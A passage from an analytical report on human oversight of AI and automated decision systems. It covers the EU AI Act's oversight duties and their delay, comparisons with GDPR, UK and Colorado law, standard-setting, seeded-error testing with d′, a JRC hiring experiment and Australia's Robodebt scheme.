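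Splitting the duty between provider and deployer makes sense, since neither controls everything that matters. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the likely causes of automation bias include tiredness, workload, poor training, lack of accountability and the design of the screen. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duty. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read Article 26 together with Article 14 and hold deployers responsible too.

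Enforcement is also split between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. A large company that breaks its duties as a provider or deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If a university bought such a system, the AI Office would supervise the company that designed it, and a national authority would supervise the university, which sets the officers' workload.

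### Being aware of automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. But it only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and nobody has to show that overseers rely less on the system as a result. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify people, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy.

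Knowing about a weakness is often not enough to guard against it. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues knew the limits of their automated tests but still missed most of the hidden defects.

Laux and Ruschemeier read the article more strictly. They argue that because it requires oversight to be effective, providers must take measures that actually make automation bias less likely. They also want technical standards to refer to the latest research on this bias.

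Even on this reading, the duty would be hard to enforce. A single bad decision rarely proves that the overseer was biased, and re-running the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to rely on experts who review the conditions overseers work under, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention.

Regulators also need to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that it will select minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and misses the target. But picking one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer may still consider the selection fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on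 such statistics, so the provider's figure would not settle whether the selection was discriminatory.

One reason for the cautious wording is that researchers are still unsure what causes automation bias in these systems and what reduces it. Another is that a stricter duty could make overseers too distrustful of the systems' outputs. Providers might protect themselves by encouraging overseers to reject sound outputs, which would harm deployers and people who lost a correct decision. A law that required results would therefore need to count wrongly rejected outputs too.

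### The delay, and the systems that may escape

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26. Their start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Much of the Act kept its timetable. For example, the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system still applied from August 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

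The delay does more than postpone the duties, because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the amending regulation, this exemption covers a whole "type and model", so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then can go on selling identical ones.

Suppose a provider sells a hiring tool to one employer in November 2027 and to 50 more in 2029. If the design hasn't changed significantly, the provider doesn't have to meet Article 14 for those sales, and the employers don't have to assign trained overseers under Article 26. A competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 has to comply in full, and so do its customers.

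The final deadline for public authorities is 2 August 2030, according to the consolidated law reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, gave it as 31 December 2030, but that date is for AI in certain large EU databases, such as those for visas and borders.

| System | Duties apply to new systems from | Rule for systems already on the market |
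|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Whichever date above applies | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of certain large EU databases, if on the market before 2 August 2027 | Whichever date above applies | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |

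Article 14 may never fully apply to some products. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well, and it can limit how the matching parts of the AI Act apply to those products. Machinery is exempt from the Act's oversight duties. By August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to machinery law equivalent to provisions of the Act that include Article 14 but not the deployer's duty in Article 26.

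The case for the delay is that the harmonised standards were late, as were many of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the law. These are European technical standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to meet the law once the EU's Official Journal has cited them. Without them, a company would have had to guess what effective oversight meant, and perhaps rebuild its product when the standards arrived. The European Union argued that applying the duties on time would have raised costs by more than keeping the original date was worth.

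Critics accept that companies may need time but object to how the delay treats systems sold before it ends. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Soares that a hiring system sold before December 2027 could stay outside the law indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, said the timetable encouraged companies to rush out their riskiest systems, because those carry the most obligations. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the delay for a different reason. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has postponed them without fixing this.

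The original Act already exempted existing systems. For listed uses, the amendment gave companies another 16 months to qualify. Many companies may still lose the exemption because their AI products change often, but that depends on how regulators interpret "significant changes". The exemption also gives providers a reason to keep an old design, even if a new one would help overseers catch more errors.

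The delay in standards is a good reason to postpone the duties, but not to exempt a private employer's hiring tool forever. The EU could have set a final deadline for private deployers, as it did for public authorities.

### How other laws compare

Other laws make different choices about when a person gets involved and who can enforce the duty.

| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Colorado, SB 26-189 |
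|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Listed areas and safety parts of products | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Decisions in seven areas that a tool materially influences |
| Who has the duty | Provider and deployer | Organisation responsible for the data | Organisation responsible for the data | Developer and deployer |
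| When a person acts | While the system is in use | Usually when someone challenges a decision | Usually when someone challenges a decision | When someone challenges an adverse decision |
| Who enforces it | National authorities and the AI Office | Data protection authorities, and individuals in court | Information Commissioner's Office, and individuals in court | State attorney general only |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | May 2018 | February 2026 | January 2027 |

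All four mainly prescribe a process, and none sets a share of errors that the person must catch.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

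The weak point is the word "solely", because an organisation might try to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

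The UK inherited Article 22 but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make most significant decisions entirely by machine. They must tell people about each such decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

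A decision now counts as solely automated in the UK if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The test determines who gets the safeguards, but it doesn't oblige anyone to involve a person from the start. A recruiter who rejects every candidate the software marks in red is not meaningfully involved, so those candidates keep their right to challenge the result. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, involvement counts only if the person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it.

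Employers don't always apply this test well. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked at recruitment tools that employers described as supporting human decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many of them were used without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also found that organisations were applying the idea inconsistently. The regulator consulted on new guidance between March and May 2026. Guidance may help, but an employer that wrongly believes its staff are meaningfully involved won't tell candidates about the safeguards, so candidates may never learn that they could have used them.

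In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as education, jobs, housing and lending. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review".

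Colorado defines that phrase in more detail than the UK does. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, training for the task, and enough information to understand the tool's output and its main limitations. They must consider the relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". A loan officer who only reread the score, without looking at the applicant's income and debts, would fail this test.

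The rest of the law weakens this definition. Deployers must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". EPIC, a US privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many industries likely to use these tools are exempt and that individuals can't sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

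The law requires the attorney general to report each January, from 2028, how many cases the office has brought and how many companies failed to fix a violation in time. These reports resemble the wiretap reports that Rotenberg praised, but the requirement expires on 1 January 2030, so it guarantees only two of them.

### Ben Green's critique

These laws assume that a person assigned to oversee an AI system can do so. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required that officials remain free to overrule it, and some required meaningful human involvement.

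Green argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require. They often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and when they overrule it they often make the decision worse. An EU experiment on hiring and lending has since added to these doubts. Green thought ineffective oversight could do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe. A government agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise struggle to defend, and then blame its frontline staff when the tool harms someone.

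He proposed that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify giving it any role in the decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that flags claims for possible fraud (the case and its figures are invented). The agency would first have to explain why a statistical prediction is a fair reason to investigate someone. It would then run a seeded-error test, mixing 40 valid claims that the software had wrongly flagged into its caseworkers' normal load of 20 claims a day. If the caseworkers cleared 30 of the 40, the other ten claimants would have wrongly lost their payments. The public review would have to decide whether that error rate was acceptable, and the agency could not answer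 criticism just by saying that a person checks every case.

EU law has a weaker version of this requirement. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* requires public authorities to assess the impact of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. Companies must do the same if they use such systems to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. The assessment has to describe the planned human oversight, but the authority or company doesn't have to prove that the oversight works or get the public's approval.

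The best reply to Green is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) add accountability and empathy. They describe a teacher who notices that a student keeps doing badly, talks to the student and learns that they are caring for siblings at home. The teacher can then extend a deadline or arrange support. The student's marks may be accurate, so a seeded-error test would find nothing wrong, and a review held before the school adopted its software could not have foreseen this student's circumstances.

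The evidence on errors is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person tends to help on tasks that people do better than the AI. This supports testing oversight task by task, which Green's proposal would require anyway.

But the reply doesn't justify the laws as they stand. A teacher can show empathy only if they have time to talk to the student and the power to change something. Corrêa and colleagues themselves conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these purposes, in part because it lacks rules on how organisations should arrange oversight.

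Green's proposal has practical problems too. An agency that wants a tool has an incentive to design an easy test, and a small council may not have the staff to design any test. Public review will help only if someone outside the agency has the data and expertise to challenge it.

A legislature could combine the two by requiring evidence before a system is used and also giving each person access to a human. In the benefits example, the agency would publish its test result and the caseworkers' workload during the test. If it later raised that workload from 20 claims a day to 40, it would have to repeat the test before relying on the caseworkers again. Each claimant could also ask for a review by someone with the authority to change the decision and the time to read the evidence. The law would keep payments going until the review was finished, because a person who needs the money for this month's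 rent can't wait three months for an appeal.

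## Turning the duty into standards and tests

Before engineers can build for "effective oversight" or auditors can check for it, someone has to divide the duty into smaller requirements and attach a test to each. In the EU, this work falls mainly to two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. By early December 2026, the Official Journal had cited one harmonised standard under the AI Act, and it does not cover human oversight.

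### Where the standards stand

That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. The provider still has to show by other means that people can oversee its product.

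The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is a draft. In February 2026, oversight still shared a draft with logging and transparency, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. The committee then gave oversight its own part. The public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, ran until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

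The draft of EN 18286 failed to win enough votes in an enquiry that closed at the end of January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, yet the Commission cited the final version less than nine months later. At roughly the same pace, the oversight standard would arrive in late June 2027, about five months before the duties begin for listed uses such as hiring, which leaves little time to redesign a product. A further delay to the standard would not move the deadline, because the amended Act uses fixed dates, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out.

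Two related international standards come from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but neither gives a presumption of meeting the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42105 offers guidance on human oversight. ISO/IEC 42001 covers managing AI across a whole organisation, and CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) made it a European standard too. According to the ETUC newsletter, nobody intends to harmonise it under the Act, though a buyer could easily mistake its European status for legal approval. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence of an organisation's procedures but does not show whether its overseers catch errors.

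| Standard | Subject | Status | Presumption of meeting the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Ballot on the draft closed in February 2026; in final production in June | No |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; enquiry closed in October 2026 | Only if the Official Journal cites the final version |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI in an organisation | In force; a European standard since March 2026 | No |
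| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers | Cited in October 2026 | Yes, for Article 17 only |

BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft oversight standard as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Even when finished, the standard may therefore do little about workload, which the deployer controls.

### Who oversees what, and for what purpose

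An organisation has to know whose work it is testing before it writes a test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where people and an AI system do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene.

The main example is a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. The task layer contains the AI tool, the radiologists or emergency doctors who read the scans and decide on treatment, and the hospital's protocols and computer systems. The tool highlights suspicious areas and gives the probability of a bleed. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, safety officers who watch for a gradual loss of accuracy, the software that records the diagnoses, and the time the hospital allows for this work. One person can work in both layers. A radiologist using the tool to read a scan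 becomes its overseer when they notice that it is wrong.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three kinds:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. A hospital committee might limit the tool to certain groups of patients.
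- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer might use patient reports to make the provider retrain the tool.

The framework also distinguishes three increasingly demanding aims, each needing a different test. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. The hospital could test this by switching the tool off without warning and timing how long it takes for every waiting scan to reach a radiologist. The next is error detection, which a seeded-error test measures. The most demanding is synergy, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. Testing this requires comparing radiologists alone, the tool alone and the two together on the same scans.

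The writers of a standard have to choose among these aims. If they required synergy, many products would not comply, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. If they required only handover, a hospital could comply with overseers who notice nothing until the tool breaks down.

The table shows how some of the AI Act's requirements might become features and checks for the brain-scan tool. The entries are illustrations and do not come from any standard.

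| What overseers must be able to do | What an engineer could build | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Notice unexpected performance | An alert when doctors start overruling the tool twice as often as usual | Run scans from an unfamiliar machine and see whether the alert reaches a safety officer |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that hides the tool's answer until the doctor has recorded a first reading | Run a seeded-error test with and without this feature |
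| Override an output | A one-step correction that replaces the tool's result in the patient's record | Override 20 test results and confirm that all 20 corrections reach the treating doctor |
| Stop the system | A switch that sends every scan to the ordinary queue | Hold an unannounced drill and time it |

An auditor could check the override and the switch in an afternoon, but checking for automation bias takes weeks and requires the hospital's own staff.

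Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that neither of two overseers would take responsibility. The template is useful for finding such gaps before a system is put into use, but nobody has yet shown that organisations that complete it have fewer accidents. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be impossible for systems made of many interacting AI agents.

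### What 1,411 professionals did with AI advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the hiring and lending experiment that added to the doubts about human oversight. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for performance at work. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back to the lender. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict these results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality among other facts, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

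Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if the chosen applicants did well. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic one. Those with advice saw an overall grade and a grade for each relevant characteristic, and could ignore both. The researchers also told them whether relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate.

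The professionals followed even the AI's strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often, but the generic AI still affected who was successful. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic AI, choices moved towards men and away from Italians. In the report's detailed analysis, the existing bias against men shrank overall, and turned into a bias against women among male professionals. The report's summary describes this less specifically, as a new bias against women.

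The Commission's summaries of the experiment are both true, although they seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) stated that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stated that they were "just as likely" to follow an AI whether it was fair or not. The 2024 article compares overseers with people who follow every recommendation, and the 2025 article compares the fair AI with the unfair one. A weak influence can still do harm if it always pushes the same way. If advice changed five in every 100 choices between a man and a woman, an employer making 1,000 such choices would give 50 jobs to different people.

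The 2024 article also suggests that people's prejudices affected when they ignored the AI. The full report gives less support for this, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much without AI as with it.

Ignoring the advice cost the professionals money. Bank staff with the generic AI chose applicants who repaid about 110 units on average, when following the AI would have brought in about 120. Bank staff without AI got 109. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues therefore conclude in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the problem was "algorithm aversion" rather than automation bias. The AI's advantage is probably overstated, since its training data came from the same 528 applicants. Still, a test of oversight has to count the sound advice people reject as well as the bad advice they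 accept.

Asking overseers how they work cannot replace such a test. In the experiment, people's reported reliance on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. They also rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though they had read a description of the one they were using.

Picking strangers to do sums was an unfamiliar task, and the professionals had no feedback on how their choices turned out. Trained overseers might do better in their own jobs. But an auditor with a checklist would have approved this arrangement, because the professionals had explanations, complete freedom to overrule the AI and a plain warning about discrimination.

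### Running a seeded-error test

A provider can run a seeded-error test while developing its product, but only the deployer can run one with its own staff and workload.

1. Collect errors that the AI has really made, or could plausibly make, covering each type that matters. Have two experts agree on the right answer to each case before using it.
2. Decide how common the planted errors will be. A low rate is more realistic but makes the test longer. Fifty errors require 1,000 cases at a rate of 5%, and 5,000 cases at 1%.
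3. Mix the errors into ordinary work at the ordinary pace. Tell staff that tests take place, but not when. Have somebody intercept each planted case before it can affect a real person, and allow for the time it takes away from real cases.
4. Count four results: errors caught, errors missed, correct outputs wrongly rejected, and correct outputs accepted.
5. To look for discrimination, plant pairs of files that differ only in, say, the applicant's gender, give the two versions to different officers, and compare the totals.
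6. Publish the workload and staffing with the result. Repeat the test when either of them changes, or when the provider updates the AI or the screen.

Invented figures for the brain-scan tool illustrate how to score the results. The tool marks 1,000 scans as clear, but 50 of them contain a bleed that the testers planted. The radiologists overrule the tool on 40 of those 50 scans and on 95 of the 950 that really are clear.

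The hit rate is the share of errors that people catch, here 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reject, here 95 ÷ 950 = 0.10. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a type of problem for which psychologists have a standard measure, called d′ ("d-prime"), that combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

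The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 is in the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. For the radiologists, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.10) = −1.28, so d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12.

The formula treats every scan as giving the radiologist a weaker or stronger impression that the tool is wrong. These impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for wrong outputs and one for correct outputs, and d′ is the distance between their centres. When d′ is zero, the radiologist cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The formula assumes that both curves have the same spread. It gives no finite value if either rate is exactly 0 or 1, so analysts usually add half a case to each of the four counts before calculating the rates.

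Suppose radiologists at a second hospital overrule the tool on 45 of the 50 planted errors but also on 285 of the 950 clear scans. The rates are 0.90 and 0.30, so d′ = 1.28 + 0.52 ≈ 1.81. These radiologists catch more errors because they overrule more readily, but they seem worse at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

That may be the right policy, because a missed bleed can kill. The second hospital catches five more bleeds but carries out 190 more unnecessary second looks, or 38 for each extra bleed caught. d′ helps identify the remedy. If it is low, overseers need better information, more training or more time. If it is high but overseers still let too many errors through, the hospital can tell them to overrule more readily, or stop penalising them for doing so.

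The measure also helps to judge a new design. When Hossain and colleagues redesigned an agent's approval prompt, volunteers refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The overall refusal rates give a d′ of about 1.3 with the plain prompt and 1.8 with the new one, so volunteers were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones with the new prompt, not just warier.

### How much a result proves, and what counts as a pass

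If radiologists catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89% (the 95% Wilson interval). Even if they caught all 50, they could still miss about 7% of errors in the long run. The difference in d′ between the two hospitals, 2.12 against 1.81, could also easily be due to chance.

The interval also assumes that the 50 results are independent. If one tired radiologist handled 20 of the planted errors, or if 30 of them were nearly the same kind of bleed, the true uncertainty is greater.

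This matters once there is a pass mark. Suppose the tool misses 20 bleeds in every 10,000 scans and the hospital decides that no more than five may get past its radiologists. They must then catch at least 15 of the 20, or 75%. A result of 40 out of 50, or 80%, doesn't establish a pass, because the interval means that between two and seven of the 20 bleeds could be getting through. The hospital would need about 300 planted errors for the whole interval around an 80% result to be above 75%. If errors are planted in 5% of scans, that takes 6,000 scans. Small hospitals could pool their results if their working conditions were similar.

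There is no agreed pass mark for human oversight, and a single figure for every use would make little sense. If a better tool missed only six bleeds in 10,000 scans, the same hospital could meet its target even if its radiologists caught only one of them. The right figure depends on how often the AI is wrong, how much harm each error does and how well people would manage without the AI.

A standard could specify the test method instead. It could set a minimum number of planted errors and require deployers to report both error rates, with confidence intervals, and the workload during the test. Deployers would also have to justify and publish their target beforehand. Companies would be tempted to choose easy targets. Regulators could limit this by setting minimum targets for particular uses, starting with those, such as reading brain scans, where experts can agree on the right answer and know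 the consequences of a mistake.

### Who writes the standards and who can read them

Deciding how many missed bleeds are acceptable is partly a moral choice, and patients and overseers have as much reason to take part as engineers do. The Commission recognised this in its 2023 request for AI standards, which required "effective participation" by the relevant groups, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First edition of the AI standardization ‘Inclusiveness’ Newsletter*. JTC 21 set up a group to encourage this participation and surveyed its participants in 2025.

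Participation takes time and money, however. Following the dispute over EN 18286 to the end meant setting aside five days for a meeting in March 2026, in London or online, after the editor had proposed answers to 1,288 comments. A software company can pay an employee to do that, but some organisations cannot afford even to join. ETUC (2024) reported that Belgian environmental, social and consumer groups had asked their government to remove the barrier to joining the national standards body, because fees and a lack of resources kept many of them out.

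ETUC (2025) described standard-setting as "primarily for business and by business", and considered this normal as long as others can take part when a standard affects them. The committees need businesses' technical knowledge, because a requirement that engineers can't meet won't protect anyone. But a committee made up mostly of providers has little reason to write a test that many of its members' products would fail.

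People outside the committees also find it hard to follow the work, partly because confidentiality rules cover every project in progress. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight and at least €74.40 for the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, according to its page for ISO/IEC (2025). These prices are trivial for a provider but may deter a nurse or a job applicant who wants to know what "effective oversight" will mean. BSI showed that free access is possible by inviting the public to read the draft and comment on it on its website, which recorded four comments.

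In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have given two campaign groups access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. The same reasoning should help anyone who wants to read the oversight standard once it is cited in the Official Journal, but by then the committee will have settled the text.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, asked the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, to look at its concerns about how the AI standards were being written. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman announced that the Commission had been asked to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness would let more people see the drafts, but a union or patients' group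 would still need money to send somebody to the meetings. The Commission could pay those costs and could ask the committee to try its draft tests with working radiologists and recruiters before it votes on them.

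## Buying and using AI in public services

People who need welfare benefits usually have only one agency to turn to, so they can't go elsewhere if they dislike its software, as a job applicant can. Before it starts, a public agency that plans to buy or build an AI system therefore has to ask whether it needs the system, consult its caseworkers and the people affected, write human control into the contract, pilot the system against current practice, provide an appeals process that people can use, and decide what would make it stop using the system. Many of the lessons come from simpler software, because governments automated welfare long before they had modern AI.

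### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, not machine learning. The Department of Human Services developed it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010–11. It began in 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry.

The law based each benefit payment on what a person had earned in that fortnight. The scheme instead relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's income for the year evenly over 26 fortnights. In an invented example, a student earns A$13,000 in a café from July to December, then stops work and claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights. Averaging gives the student an income of $500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the scheme would calculate an overpayment of $175 a fortnight, or $2,275 in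 all, even though the student reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate only for people whose pay is steady all year. According to an expert report for the inquiry, which its writer summarised on Austaxpolicy, that rules out many people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

A member of staff could have caught the café mistake by looking at the payslips. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that the department had the power to demand such documents but left recipients to produce them. Once the system had generated a debt, the burden of proof moved from the department to the recipient, who often needed payslips and bank statements from several years earlier and might no longer have them. IDM's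 *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the inquiry concluded "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

The scheme sent 20,000 debt notices a week at its peak in 2017 and claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people in total. These figures come from *Robodebt*, a summary by the Australian Greens, a political party, that cites the inquiry. The government had expected to save A$1.5 billion, but the scheme cost it a net A$565 million after refunds and other expenses.

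Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept Robodebt running until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The government carried out 220,439 reviews of recipients before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). Stopping at the end of 2016 would have prevented about four in five of these reviews, and most of the harm.

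### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of them specifically about automated decisions. The first was that the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It added that wherever agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear way to seek a review, websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The second was that the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

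The government accepted both in November 2023, which committed it to little more than considering them. Three years later, neither the framework nor the audit body exists. A public consultation closed in January 2025, but by November 2026 the government had given no date for a draft law, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, from the Vietnamese news service Tin Tức. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026. It would require agencies to assess the risks of automation and explain automated decisions, and would generally stop them automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The lower house was still considering the bill in November.

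Australia's information commissioner checked 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so and none had published a policy on it, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. The agencies did not need a new law to tell the public what they were doing.

Meanwhile, the government has introduced a tool that gives staff less control than the Polish clerks discussed below had. Since November 2025, it has decided how much support older people qualify for, using information collected by assessors who cannot override it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people whose health had got worse received a lower classification, and that the department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate had passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower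 house had not yet passed it at the time of that report.

A bill on disability support included a power for computers to make "evaluative determinations", meaning decisions that involve discretion or judgement. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that Parliament passed the bill in August 2026, amid denials about automation and the role of the software company Palantir.

### Deciding whether to automate at all

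An agency should first write down the problem, the decision it wants to automate and the law that governs that decision. Robodebt would have failed at this step, because the law required fortnightly earnings and the scheme used yearly ones. The Royal Commission recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law. It also recommended that the social services department finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it had not, so that officials could not leave unwelcome advice in draft.

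Savings targets make it harder to answer honestly. Once a finance ministry has budgeted for the expected savings, stopping the project leaves a gap that someone must fill. The inquiry therefore recommended that agencies document the data and assumptions behind such savings and let the finance department test them. It would also help to leave the savings out of the budget until a pilot has produced them.

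In 2011, fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people in Poland got a place on programmes such as training or subsidised work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, explain that finding more money was politically and economically difficult, so the labour ministry introduced a formula for deciding who could apply. Better sorting might have sent the places to people who would gain most from them, but it could not create more places. Deciding whom to turn away is a political choice, and an agency that leaves it to a formula should at least say so. Green would also require democratic approval before the agency used the formula.

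### Why Polish clerks rarely overruled the computer

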